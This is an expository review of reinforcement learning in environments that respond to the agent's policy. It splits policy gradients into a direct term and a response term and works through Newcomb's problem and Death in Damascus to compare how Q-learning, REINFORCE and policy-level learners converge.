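# Policy search and action-value learning when the environment responds to the policy

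## Environments that respond to a policy, and two ways to learn in them

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. Its standard theory assumes that the environment reacts only to the agent's actions. Some environments also react to the rule the agent uses to choose its actions, because other people or programs know or can predict that rule. A learning method that doesn't account for this second reaction can settle on behaviour that looks best in every trial but earns less than the agent could have earned.

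*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with an autonomous car that has to arrive quickly and avoid collisions. Suppose that, in a trial, the car picks a careful or an aggressive driving style at random each morning. Other drivers do not know which it has picked, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day. Careful days bring fewer accidents, and this presumably outweighs the longer journeys, so the trial favours careful driving. The manufacturer then sells the careful car widely. Other drivers read about it or meet it on the road, learn that it rarely takes risks, and start to cut in front of it and deny it right of way. Journeys become much longer than they were in the trial, and some of the safety gain disappears as well. Bell and colleagues cite reports of human drivers bullying timid autonomous cars, so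 the example has some basis in fact. The trial correctly measured how each style performs when other drivers do not know what to expect from the car, but it could not measure how a careful policy performs once they expect it.

The state s is the situation the agent is in, the action a is what it does there, and the reward r is a number it receives as a result. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards over time, usually weighted by a discount factor γ below 1 so that later rewards count less. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of the field, the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

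In a policy-dependent environment, transitions and rewards also depend on the deployed policy, the one actually in use. Bell and colleagues define a *Newcomblike decision process*, named after Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a predictor. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a discount factor, a transition function T(s, a, π) and a reward function R(s, a, s′, π), where s′ is the next state. Both functions have values even for actions that π never takes, so what an untried action would have earned is always defined. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) reached nearly the same object from the study of forecasts that change what they forecast. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, they write M(π) for the ordinary decision process, with transitions P_π and rewards r_π, that exists while π is deployed. Conventional reinforcement learning is the special case in which M(π)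 is the same for every π, as Chen and Huang (2025) observe in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*.

Neither definition restricts how the environment responds. In a game, the other players would choose their best replies to the policy. Other drivers mostly don't do this, and Bell and colleagues doubt that people reason rationally about rare, severe events like crashes. The response also doesn't have to come from a person. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes environments that keep a copy of the agent's program, train the copy alongside the original, and run it to determine what the agent would do if, for example, all its past rewards had been zero.

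### Learning the values of actions

The action value q_π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards, while π remains the deployed policy. Q-learning estimates action values with a table that holds one entry, Q(s, a), for each state and action. The agent looks up the entries for its current state and usually takes the action with the highest one, though now and then it tries another. It observes the reward r and the next state s′. Then it moves the entry for the action it took a fraction α of the way towards what the latest step suggests:

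Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′ and serves as an estimate of the best return from there on. The cycle then repeats from s′. In Q-learning, the table and the rule for trying other actions together determine the policy, which is not stored separately.

For the car, the table would hold one number for careful driving and one for aggressive driving. Each number averages the outcomes of driving that way, given the car's reputation at the time. If the reputation changes, both numbers drift, but the table doesn't record that a change of policy caused the drift. Bell and colleagues proved that if a learner of this type settles on a policy, its actions are the best ones given how the environment responds to that policy. They left policy-gradient methods, the other large family, to later work.

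### Searching over policies

Policy search adjusts or compares policies directly by the return they earn. The crudest version would run a careful fleet for one year and an aggressive fleet the next, then keep whichever did better. Other drivers would have time to learn how each fleet behaves, so the yearly totals would include the effects of their reaction. Such a search is slow and costly, and it is impractical with more than a handful of candidate policies.

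The usual method is the policy gradient. The policy's probabilities depend on adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, and the method moves θ a small step in the direction it estimates will increase the return. In REINFORCE, the basic version, the agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes and adds up the rewards that followed each action. It then shifts θ to make actions followed by high returns more probable and the others less probable, and collects new episodes with the updated policy.

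REINFORCE adjusts the policy directly and scores it by the return it earned. Whether it accounts for how the environment reacts to the policy depends on which gradient it estimates. Distinguishing the possible gradients requires writing the return as a function of two policies.

### A direct term and a response term

Let V(π, π′) be the expected return of playing π in the environment M(π′) that π′ brings about. For example, V(careful, aggressive) is the expected return of a careful car among drivers who expect an aggressive one. The random trial compared careful and aggressive driving in the same environment, so it varied the first argument of V and held the second fixed. After the release, the manufacturer gets V(π, π), because the policy π it released also brings about the environment.

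Now let θ change a little. It occurs twice in V(π_θ, π_θ), so by the chain rule the slope has two parts:

slope of V(π, π) = slope in the first place, with the second fixed + slope in the second place, with the first fixed

The first part is the direct term: what the agent gains by choosing actions differently in an unchanged environment. The second is the response term, the gain or loss from the environment's reaction to the changed policy. Together they make up the total gradient. (All this assumes that the environment responds smoothly. Where a small change of policy makes the response jump, there is no slope to split.)

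Researchers studying prediction had already made the same division. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (2021) writes the loss of a predictive model as L(θ₁, θ₂), where θ₁ stands for the model and θ₂ for the data that a deployed model induces, and distinguishes the two components of the gradient. The algorithm in *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) computes the two components separately and adds them.

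An example from *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that following the direct term alone can increase the loss. A forecaster announces a number θ, which shifts the mean of the quantity being forecast to εθ, and the loss is half the squared error. The expected loss is ½(ε − 1)²θ² plus a constant, so the best announcement is zero. The direct term of the slope is (1 − ε)θ, while the total slope is (ε − 1)²θ. When ε is greater than 1, these have opposite signs, so a forecaster who starts at any nonzero θ and follows the direct term downhill keeps moving away from zero indefinitely.

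### Where REINFORCE drops the response

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives the REINFORCE estimator in five steps, roughly as follows. Here τ is a trajectory (the full sequence of states and actions in an episode), R(τ) is its return, ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ, and E is an average over trajectories.

1. The expected return is J(θ) = Σ P(τ; θ) R(τ), summed over trajectories. The probability P(τ; θ) is a product: the chance of the first state, times the policy's probability π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) for every action, times the environment's probability p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) for every transition.
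2. Take the slope: ∇J = Σ ∇P(τ; θ) R(τ).
3. Since ∇P = P ∇log P, the sum becomes an average that the agent can estimate from sampled episodes: ∇J = E[ R(τ) ∇log P(τ; θ) ].
4. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. Only the policy's terms in it depend on θ, so the terms for the first state and for the transitions vanish: ∇J = E[ R(τ) Σ ∇log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ].
5. An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so each action needs only the return from its own time onward, Gₜ: ∇J = E[ Σ ∇log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) Gₜ ].

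Step 4 drops the environment's reaction to the policy, and step 2 has already dropped part of it by treating R(τ) as a constant. The *Guide* and Liu's course notes, *Policy Gradients*, give the same reason, which is that the dynamics do not depend on θ. This is true in an ordinary decision process, and it lets the agent estimate the slope without knowing how its environment works. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* that researchers have traditionally owned the simulator that generates their data. A simulator's dynamics do not change in response to the policy unless someone programs them to, so researchers have seldom had reason to doubt the assumption.

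In a policy-dependent environment, the transitions and the rewards both depend on θ. Step 2 then leaves a term for the slope of the rewards, and step 4 leaves one for the slope of log p. Together they make up the response term, and *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2026) restores both in its version of the theorem. An agent that uses the textbook estimator anyway will see no sign of the error in its average return, which is correct because its episodes come from M(π), the environment as it currently responds. The slope it estimates is wrong because the estimator assumes the environment would stay at M(π) even if the policy changed.

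The direct term still accounts for delayed reactions to the agent's actions. Liu points out that changing θ alters which states the agent visits, and that the formula allows for this without differentiating the environment. If another driver sees the car brake and cuts in a second later, that is a consequence of braking, and Gₜ includes it. The estimator misses reactions that reach the agent other than through the actions it credits, such as those due to a reputation that existed before the episode began.

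Averaging Gₜ over everything that can follow an action yields that action's value. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly writes the slope in a frozen environment in terms of action values. In the present notation:

direct term = 1/(1 − γ) × Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π_θ(a | s) q_π(s, a)

Here d(s) is the share of discounted time that the policy spends in state s. The correct action values and d(s) are enough to compute the direct term without running another episode. The term therefore contains no information about the environment's reaction to the policy beyond what is in the action values. REINFORCE and Q-learning search the space of policies differently, but neither uses any further information about this reaction.

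### Stable and optimal policies

When the environment responds to the policy, a policy can be best in two senses. Perdomo and colleagues distinguished them for prediction in *Performative Prediction* (2020), and Mandal and colleagues extended the distinction to reinforcement learning. A policy π is *stable* if no other policy does better in the environment that π brings about, that is, if V(π, π) ≥ V(π′, π) for every π′. It is *optimal* if no other policy does better in the environment that policy brings about than π does in the environment π brings about, that is, if V(π, π) ≥ V(π′, π′) for every π′. The two conditions coincide if the environment does not respond.

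Mandal and colleagues show with a single state and two actions, a and b, that otherwise they need not. Let θ be the probability with which the deployed policy takes a. Action a pays ½ − εθ and action b pays ½ + εθ, for some small positive ε. So b pays better than a whenever the policy takes a at all, yet b pays more the more often the policy takes a. Playing a with probability θ while the environment responds to θ′ earns, per step,

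V(θ, θ′) = ½ + εθ′(1 − 2θ)

When θ′ = θ, the direct term is −2εθ, which is the reward of a minus the reward of b. It is negative for every θ above zero, so both REINFORCE and Q-learning push the policy towards never taking a. The only stable policy is θ = 0, with a reward of ½. The response term is ε(1 − 2θ), so the total gradient is ε(1 − 4θ). This is zero at θ = ¼, where the reward is ½ + ε/8. At that optimum the direct term is −ε/2 and the response term is +ε/2, so a learner that followed only the direct term would move away from the optimum even if it started there.

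A learner at the stable policy gains nothing immediately by changing its policy. Basu and colleagues divide a policy's shortfall into two parts, one from playing worse in the present environment and one from having a worse environment. At the stable policy, the first part is zero. A trial of θ = ¼ in an environment that still responds to θ = 0 earns ½, as before, and the missing ε/8 appears only once the environment has responded to the new policy. Chen and Huang state that, in general, stability is neither necessary nor sufficient for optimality.

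Philosophers described the first of these conditions much earlier and called it *ratifiability*. Roughly, a decision is ratifiable if the act it selects has the highest expected utility, supposing one has made that decision. Bell and colleagues treat the policy as the decision and the action drawn from it as the act. On their stronger definition, a policy π is ratifiable in a state if every action it takes there with positive probability has the highest action value q_π.

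That this is stability again follows from a standard result, the performance difference lemma. Hold the environment at M(π), which makes it an ordinary decision process. For any rival π′, the lemma gives

V(π′, π) − V(π, π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σₛ d′(s) Σₐ [ π′(a | s) − π(a | s) ] q_π(s, a)

where d′(s) is the share of time that the rival spends in s. If π is ratifiable in every state, it already puts all its probability on the actions with the highest value, so no inner sum can be positive and no rival gains anything. Conversely, suppose that π is stable whichever state the agent starts from. If it ever took an inferior action in some state, a rival that differed from it only there would do better when starting there, which contradicts the supposition.

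The equivalence holds only with the qualifier "every state". A policy that is stable from one start may act absurdly in states it never reaches. If a policy is ratifiable only in the states it visits, it may miss a better route through the others, because the action values along that route are calculated using the policy's own bad choices later on. Mandal distinguishes a weaker, local form of stability, which weights states by the deployed policy's visits instead of the rival's and can hold where the stronger form fails.

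### Three decision theories, and the question

Decision theorists disagree about whether and how an agent should take account of predictors of its behaviour. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) sorts the main positions by what each holds fixed.

Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best causal effects. It treats anything the action cannot influence, such as a prediction already made, as fixed.

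Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. A choice can therefore count as evidence of what a predictor foresaw, even though it does not cause the prediction.

Updateless decision theory selects a whole policy, a rule for responding to observations, and evaluates it without conditioning on any of them. An updateless agent therefore follows the policy that is best *ex ante*, judged from before the problem begins, even when a later observation makes another action look better. Suppose a driver has already pushed in ahead of the car. Giving way may now be the best action available, but an updateless car would follow the rule that was best to have from the outset, given that drivers learn the rule. That rule might have it give way less often.

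The distinction between stable and optimal policies partly matches this dispute. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) considers a forecaster whose forecast affects the outcome. If the forecaster reasons causally and regards that effect as outside its causal influence, its only ratifiable forecasts are the stable ones. An evidential forecaster would give the optimal forecast. A causal agent that cannot tell whether it is the real agent or a predictor's simulation has a causal reason to care about the prediction, which may lead it to the ex ante optimal policy. But *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) gives a case in which, under one direct way of assigning the agent's beliefs, that policy is not even ratifiable.

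Policy search seems a simpler way to get updateless behaviour. V(π, π) is the expected value before the agent has observed anything, and it includes the environment's response. A search that found the policy that maximises V(π, π) would have found the best policy ex ante, and an agent that carried out that policy would behave like an updateless one. Bell and colleagues mention similar earlier work, in which learners assign values to policies instead of actions and converge on the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider. However, the most common form of policy search estimates a slope without the response term. MacDermott and colleagues also caution that selecting a policy does not have the updateless effect if the evaluation still conditions on what the agent has observed. Does searching over policies yield updateless behaviour, and if only some searches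 do, how do their estimates include the environment's response?

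## Newcomb's problem as a learning task

Newcomb's problem is perhaps the simplest policy-dependent environment, since it consists of a predictor and one choice between two actions. Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. In *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), participants enter a facility where a predictor examines them before they see two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the participant to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Participants can take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing).

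Causal decision theory recommends two-boxing because the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and either way taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. Evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing because people who one-box usually get the $1 million. If the predictor is right 99% of the time about either choice, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000.

A learning program plays many times and adjusts to the payoffs instead of starting from either argument. Its behaviour therefore depends on which payoffs it compares.

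### The bandit version

Bell and colleagues turn the problem into a bandit, a decision process with a single state, where each episode is one choice. The transparent box contains 5, and the opaque box contains either 10 or nothing. The predictor knows the agent's policy but not which action the agent will draw from it. If the deployed policy one-boxes with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p, whichever action the agent then draws. One-boxing therefore pays 10p on average, and two-boxing pays 5 + 10p.

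Suppose the agent one-boxes with probability p while the predictor responds to a policy that one-boxes with probability p′. The expected return is

V(p, p′) = p × 10p′ + (1 − p)(5 + 10p′) = 5 − 5p + 10p′

The direct term is −5, because one-boxing more often means giving up the transparent box more often. The response term is +10, because the predictor fills the opaque box more often. The total gradient is +5. Once the predictor has responded, the policy is worth V(p, p) = 5 + 5p, which rises from 5 for a committed two-boxer to 10 for a committed one-boxer. The optimal policy is p = 1, but the only stable policy is p = 0. Neither the direct term nor the total gradient depends on p, so a learner that follows either one keeps moving until p reaches 0 or 1.

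### Four learners

Let each learner begin at p = ½, where the average return is 7.5.

Q-learning keeps one entry for each action. With a single state and no future to discount, its update reduces to Q(a) ← (1 − α) Q(a) + αr, so each entry is a running average of what that action has recently paid. At p = ½ the entries approach 5 for one-boxing and 10 for two-boxing, and the agent shifts towards two-boxing. By the time p has fallen to 0.1, the entries are heading for 1 and 6. Both have dropped, but two-boxing is still ahead by 5, so the shift continues and the average return sinks towards 5. (This supposes that p changes slowly enough for both entries to keep up.)

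REINFORCE needs a parameter, so let p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The slope of log π is then 1 − p for one-boxing and −p for two-boxing. Weighting each slope by the action's probability and its average reward gives the expected update:

p(1 − p) × 10p − (1 − p)p × (5 + 10p) = −5p(1 − p)

The true slope of the return with respect to θ is +5p(1 − p). At every p strictly between 0 and 1, REINFORCE's estimate of this slope has, on average, the correct magnitude but the wrong sign. Subtracting the average return from each reward, a common way to reduce noise, doesn't help because it leaves the expected update unchanged.

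This result comes from a calculation, and there appears to be no published run of REINFORCE on Bell and colleagues' bandit. With small steps, a run should differ from the calculation only by sampling noise.

A finite-difference learner deploys two nearby policies, p + δ and p − δ, and compares their average returns. The averages differ by 10δ, and dividing by the distance 2δ gives a slope of +5, so the learner moves towards one-boxing. At p = ½, the reward from a single episode has a standard deviation of about 5.6, while for δ = 0.05 the two averages differ by only 0.5. The learner therefore needs roughly a thousand episodes under each policy before that difference is twice its standard error.

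The last learner is a bandit algorithm whose options are whole policies. If it has five policies, with p equal to 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1, the average returns it records for them approach 5, 6.25, 7.5, 8.75 and 10, so it ends up one-boxing every time.

Both successes depend on what the predictor responds to. Mandal considers learners that draw a policy at random at the start of each episode, and assumes that the environment responds to the policy drawn rather than to the mixture. If the predictor instead knows only the mixture, which one-boxes with average probability m, then policy p earns 5 − 5p + 10m. The 10m term is the same for every policy, so p = 0 looks best and the learner ends up two-boxing. The manufacturer's trial of careful and aggressive driving had this fault, since other drivers knew only the mixture.

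The closest published experiment, in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), compares whole policies. The transparent box holds 1 and the opaque one up to 10. The predictor reads the policy with accuracy c and predicts one-boxing with probability (2c − 1)p + 1 − c. The direct term is then −1 and the response term is 10(2c − 1), so one-boxing is optimal when c exceeds 0.55. The agent, designed to plan for the worst case, one-boxed above that accuracy and two-boxed below it. This confirms that comparing whole policies selects the right one, but the agent had nothing to learn because it computed each candidate policy's value from payoffs and an accuracy it knew in advance.

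### Where a value learner can settle

Bell and colleagues' Theorem 2 shows that the Q-learning result holds in any policy-dependent environment for any value-based learner that meets two conditions, whatever the details of its update rule. First, the learner must be greedy in the limit, which means that for any positive margin, however small, the probability of taking an action whose estimated value is at least that margin below the highest estimate goes to zero. Second, its estimates must be accurate in the limit, which means that if its policy converges, they converge to the true action values under the limiting policy. If such a learner's policy converges, the limiting policy is strongly ratifiable in every state the learner visits infinitely often, meaning that in those states it takes only actions with the highest action value under that policy.

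In outline, the proof is by contradiction. Suppose the limiting policy takes action a in some state with positive probability, even though action b is worth more there by some gap. Since the entries become accurate, b's entry eventually exceeds a's by at least half the gap. Greediness then drives the probability of a to zero, contradicting the assumption. In the Newcomb bandit, the gap is 5 in favour of two-boxing at every p, so p = 0 is the only possible limit.

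Exploration matters for the accuracy condition because if the agent stops trying an action, the entry for that action can stay wrong forever. Bell and colleagues show that Q-learning meets the condition if the environment responds continuously to the policy, the learner tries every action infinitely often and its learning rates are suitable. The same holds for SARSA, a variant that updates towards the value of the action the agent takes next instead of the highest-valued one. The theorem also covers learners that replace the table with a neural network, as long as their estimates converge to the true values.

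Theorem 5 drops the assumption of endless exploration and requires accurate entries only for the actions the agent keeps taking. It shows only that the limit is *weakly ratifiable*, meaning that all actions the policy takes with positive probability have equal action values. Every deterministic policy, including one-boxing, is weakly ratifiable because it takes only one action, so there is no second value to compare.

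A learner that explores less can do better in Newcomb's problem. Take a purely greedy learner whose action values both start at zero. If it breaks the tie in favour of one-boxing, its policy is p = 1, so the opaque box is full and it receives 10. It then keeps one-boxing and receives 10 each time. If it breaks the tie in favour of two-boxing, it receives 5 and keeps two-boxing.

Less exploration is no general remedy, though, as another of Bell and colleagues' examples shows. Again there are two actions, and p is the probability of the first:

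- the first action pays 1 − 100(p − ½)²
- the second action pays −100(p − ½)²

The first action always gives 1 more reward than the second, but both rewards fall as the policy moves away from choosing the actions with equal probability. If p is the probability of the first action, the policy's value is p − 100(p − ½)². The derivative of this value has a direct term of 1 and a response term of −200(p − ½), which cancel at the optimum, p = 0.505, where the value is 0.5025. The optimal policy gives positive probability to two actions with unequal values, so it isn't even weakly ratifiable. Only the deterministic policies, p = 0 and p = 1, are weakly ratifiable, and their values are −25 and −24, so no learner covered by either theorem can converge to a policy with a value above −24. A learner that follows the direct term converges to p = 1.

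In the Newcomb bandit, converging to the wrong limit loses half of the attainable return. Here the loss is about 24.5, and increasing the arbitrary factor of 100 would make it as large as one likes. A finite-difference learner finds the optimum, apart from noise. A bandit over whole policies comes close if its options include p = ½, which has a return of 0.5. If its only options were the two deterministic policies, it would also choose the one with a return of −24.

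### Does repetition teach one-boxing?

These results seem to contradict a common view in discussions of decision theory that any reinforcement learner will one-box if it faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly, because one-boxing earns more money. Most of the conflict disappears once we specify what the predictor tracks and what the learner assigns values to.

In many versions of the problem, the predictor foresees the action itself with a fixed accuracy c, even if the agent randomises. With Bell and colleagues' payoffs, one-boxing then pays 10c and two-boxing pays 5 + 10(1 − c). Neither amount depends on the policy, so the response term is zero. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary decision process. Q-learning and REINFORCE both learn to one-box when c exceeds 0.75.

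In an early experiment with this version, Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, imagined an underwater robot that must decide whether to repair a leaking oil well while someone else decides about a second leak. Repairing corresponds to one-boxing. It costs 2,000 if the prediction is that the other party will repair too, and 4,000 if not. Leaving the leak alone costs 1,000 or 3,000, respectively. They trained a SARSA learner for 10,000 steps at a range of fixed prediction accuracies and averaged the results over 50 runs. The learner came to repair the leak at high accuracies and leave it alone at low ones, and it chose more or less at random near 0.75.

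The match with the threshold above arises because the two problems have equivalent payoffs. Writing the costs as negative rewards, adding 4,000 to each and dividing by 200 gives 10, 0, 15 and 5, the payoffs of Bell and colleagues' bandit. The learner is also of the same type, but SARSA learns to one-box when the predictor tracks the action, whereas it can converge only to two-boxing if the predictor tracks the policy and SARSA keeps exploring.

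Repetition can also work because the predictor learns from past play. If it predicts that the agent will repeat its previous choice, one-boxing lowers the current reward by 5 and raises the next by 10. This too is an ordinary decision process, with the previous choice as its state, and one-boxing is best when 10γ > 5, so the discount factor γ must be above ½. Q-learning can find this policy if it observes the previous choice, and REINFORCE can find it because it credits each action with later rewards. If the predictor instead uses the frequency of one-boxing over the last n rounds, the gain of 10 is spread over the next n rounds, and γ must be higher, above about 0.87 for ten rounds and 0.98 for a hundred.

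In a third argument, Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, considers an agent that faces a series of Newcomb-like problems and chooses actions that have been followed by high rewards in the past. He shows that this procedure leads the agent to act as evidential decision theory recommends, and calls the proof trivial.

Such a procedure can favour one-boxing even if the predictor reads the policy, as long as the record covers several policies. Suppose an agent one-boxed 90% of the time during the first half of its history and 10% of the time during the second. One-boxing earned an average of 9 in the first half and 1 in the second. Nine out of ten one-boxing choices fell in the first half, so their overall average is 8.2. Two-boxing earned an average of 14 in the first half and 6 in the second, but nine out of ten two-boxing choices fell in the second half, so their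 overall average is 6.8. One-boxing therefore has the higher average over the whole history, although two-boxing earned 5 more in each half. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

A Q-learner's entries can mix policies in the same way if its policy changes faster than they do. Many Q-learners take the action with the highest entry except in a small fraction of random trials, so they jump between p near 0 and p near 1. After such a jump, an entry left over from a spell of one-boxing may lead the agent back to one-boxing. It cannot stay there if it keeps exploring, because its occasional trials of two-boxing yield about 15 instead of 10 while it mostly one-boxes, which raises the entry for two-boxing until the agent switches again. Long spells of one-boxing are therefore consistent with Theorem 2, which excludes convergence to it.

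Selection among types is different because the payoffs attach to whole policies. Albert and Heiner (2001), in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, match predictors at random with players whose type the predictors can observe. One type takes its own predictability into account when calculating expected utilities and one-boxes, while the other ignores it and two-boxes. The predictors respond to the player's whole policy, and evolution favours the one-boxers. In the journal version, Albert and Heiner (2003) add an explicit causal analysis to show that the result needs no unusual causal assumptions. In the bandit's terms, the two types are policies with returns of 10 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing.

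Reinforcement-learning algorithms may seem to resemble such selection because they usually choose policies rather than single actions, as Oesterheld (2019) observes in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*. He left open which decision theory current algorithms follow. The REINFORCE calculation shows that the form of an algorithm's output doesn't settle this question. REINFORCE also outputs a policy, but it credits each reward to the action that preceded it, which leads to two-boxing against a predictor that reads the policy.

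### Values that take the policy as an input

Ordinary action values fail in the Newcomb bandit because they do not record which policy was in use. Bell and colleagues mention an obvious fix, learning the expected return as a function of the policy. They thought this would avoid the failure in principle, but that its practicality remained to be seen.

In *Policy Evaluation Networks*, Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020) first generate many policies and measure the return of each. They then train a neural network to predict a policy's return from a description of the policy. Finally, they hold the network fixed and adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that increases the predicted return. This last step requires no new episodes, whereas finite differences need fresh deployments for every parameter, which Harb and colleagues consider intractable for large policies.

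For the Newcomb bandit, the training data would be pairs of a policy p and the return it earned. A network that fitted them well would learn 5 + 5p, and following its slope upward would lead to p = 1. The network estimates V(π, π) because each return comes from an environment responding to the policy paired with it. As with finite differences, this works only if the environment has had time to respond before the return is measured.

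If a value function takes the policy as an input, the update must also differentiate with respect to that input to give the right gradient in the Newcomb bandit. *Parameter-Based Value Functions* (Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2020) defines three functions of the policy's parameters θ: a value V(θ) for the whole policy, a value V(s, θ) for each state, and an action value Q(s, a, θ). The paper's first theorem for stochastic policies gives the usual policy gradient, with Q(s, a, θ) in place of the ordinary action value and no derivative of Q with respect to θ. This is correct in the ordinary decision processes the paper covers, but in the Newcomb bandit it again gives only the direct term, −5. The paper's theorems for learning from another policy's data include the missing derivative. In the bandit, Q is 10p for one-boxing and 5 + 10p for two-boxing, so its derivative with respect to p is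 10 for both actions. Including this derivative adds a response term of 10, which brings the total to +5.

Researchers have tested these methods only on ordinary control tasks, where the environment doesn't respond to the policy. Such tests can show whether a network can learn the value of a policy at all, which is the practical doubt that Bell and colleagues raised. Harb and colleagues began with a two-state decision process, where following the slope of either the learned function or the exact one led to the optimal policy. On CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a cart, they trained the network on policies that scored no more than 30 out of 100. For small neural-network policies, climbing the learned function led to nearly optimal scores. This worked only when they described each policy by its outputs in 20 artificial "probing" states, which they learned along with the rest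 of the network, and it failed when they used the policy's raw weights instead. On Swimmer, a simulated worm, all five of their runs beat the published scores of three standard algorithms.

All of Faccio and colleagues' variants failed on Reacher, a simulated arm that a standard algorithm quickly learns to control, and they suspected that searching through parameters is difficult there. *What About Inputing Policy in Value Function* (2020) attributes part of the trouble to using raw parameters, which can be very numerous, and warns that a function trained on few policies may give wrong slopes for new ones. *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2022) therefore returns to a small set of learned probing states.

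More computation has helped since then. Bohlinger and Peters (2025), in *Massively Scaling Explicit Policy-conditioned Value Functions*, trained V(θ) on a four-legged simulated walker, the Ant, and reached scores competitive with two leading algorithms, PPO and SAC. Using raw parameters worked, while using probing states alone did worse. But they needed at least 2,048 parallel copies of the environment, each with a differently perturbed policy, and had to keep the policy's weights within narrow bounds. With fewer copies, the walker struggled to reach a quarter of the maximum score. A simulator can easily supply thousands of copies, but if the environment consisted of people who respond to a policy's reputation, each of those policies would need its own reputation.

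Bai, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, report the strongest results so far. Their method matched or outperformed carefully tuned versions of SAC and TD3, another standard algorithm, on all eight simulated dog and humanoid tasks they tried. They cite a 2023 benchmark in which several earlier methods of this kind could not compete with TD3. They caution against crediting the policy input alone for their gains, because their system combines it with several other changes they did not test separately.

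Bai and colleagues' update includes the derivative with respect to the policy, so it could in principle capture the response term, but the way they train the value function would remove that term. To save data, they reuse each recorded transition to evaluate several policies, which is valid when the transition would have been the same under all of them. The Newcomb bandit does not meet this condition. A payoff of 15 from two-boxing, recorded when the predictor expected one-boxing, would also be used to evaluate a policy that always two-boxes and can earn only 5. Because every policy would be evaluated on the same payoffs, the estimated value of each action would not vary with the policy, and its derivative with respect to the policy would be zero. Harb and colleagues avoided this error by pairing each return only with the policy that earned it, but this takes far more data. For Swimmer, they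 ran 2,000 policies for 500 episodes each, a million episodes in all.

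## Death in Damascus and rock-paper-scissors: learning that does not settle

In the Newcomb bandit, two-boxing has the higher action value under every policy, so a learner that follows action values can settle on it. Other problems penalise an agent for being predictable. In these problems, the better action is whichever one the agent is less likely to take, so a learner that switches to it makes the other action better.

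### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper (1978) introduced the standard example in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. A man meets Death in Damascus and hears that Death will come for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo, and Death, who had expected him there all along, finds him. They explain that Death works from an appointment book, and a person dies only if the book correctly states which city he will be in. If the man decides on Aleppo, he has reason to think the book says Aleppo, so Damascus looks safer. If he decides to stay in Damascus, Aleppo looks safer for the same reason.

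Bell and colleagues model this as a bandit with a reward of 10 for surviving and 0 for dying. Death knows the policy and goes to each city with the same probability as the agent does. If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability p, the expected reward is 10(1 − p) for going there and 10p for staying in Damascus. The policy's expected reward is therefore 20p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 5 at p = ½ and is 0 if the agent always chooses the same city.

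For their experiments they use an asymmetric version, in which meeting Death in Aleppo pays 5 instead of 0. Aleppo then pays 10 − 5p and Damascus still pays 10p. The two are equal only at p = ⅔, which is therefore the only stable policy. Playing p while Death responds to p′ earns

V(p, p′) = p(10 − 5p′) + (1 − p)10p′ = 10p + 10p′ − 15pp′

Swapping p and p′ leaves this expression unchanged, because when the agent and Death are in different cities, the payoff doesn't depend on who is where. The direct and response terms are therefore equal when p′ = p. Each is 10 − 15p, so both are zero at p = ⅔, and the stable policy is also optimal. It earns 20/3, or about 6.67, compared with 5 for always going to Aleppo. REINFORCE follows a slope that is half as steep as the true one but always has the correct sign.

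### Greedy and softmax learners

An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest entry in its table with probability 1 − ε and otherwise tries another. Once ε is small, its policy is always close to p = 0 or p = 1, never to ⅔. A value learner that keeps exploring can converge only to a stable policy, so this one cannot converge.

This can greatly reduce the learner's reward. In the symmetric version, an ε-greedy policy earns 20ε(1 − ε), or about 0.2 when ε is 0.01, while the optimal policy earns 5. The learner may well spend half its days in each city, but this doesn't help, because Death knows which city the learner favours on any given day.

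A softmax learner can mix, because it takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's entry and β is a temperature that falls over time. To go to Aleppo twice as often as to Damascus, it needs an entry for Aleppo that is higher by β ln 2, about 0.69β. The environment helps maintain this gap, because if the learner goes to Aleppo too often, the reward there drops and Aleppo's entry falls. But the gap must shrink as the temperature drops.

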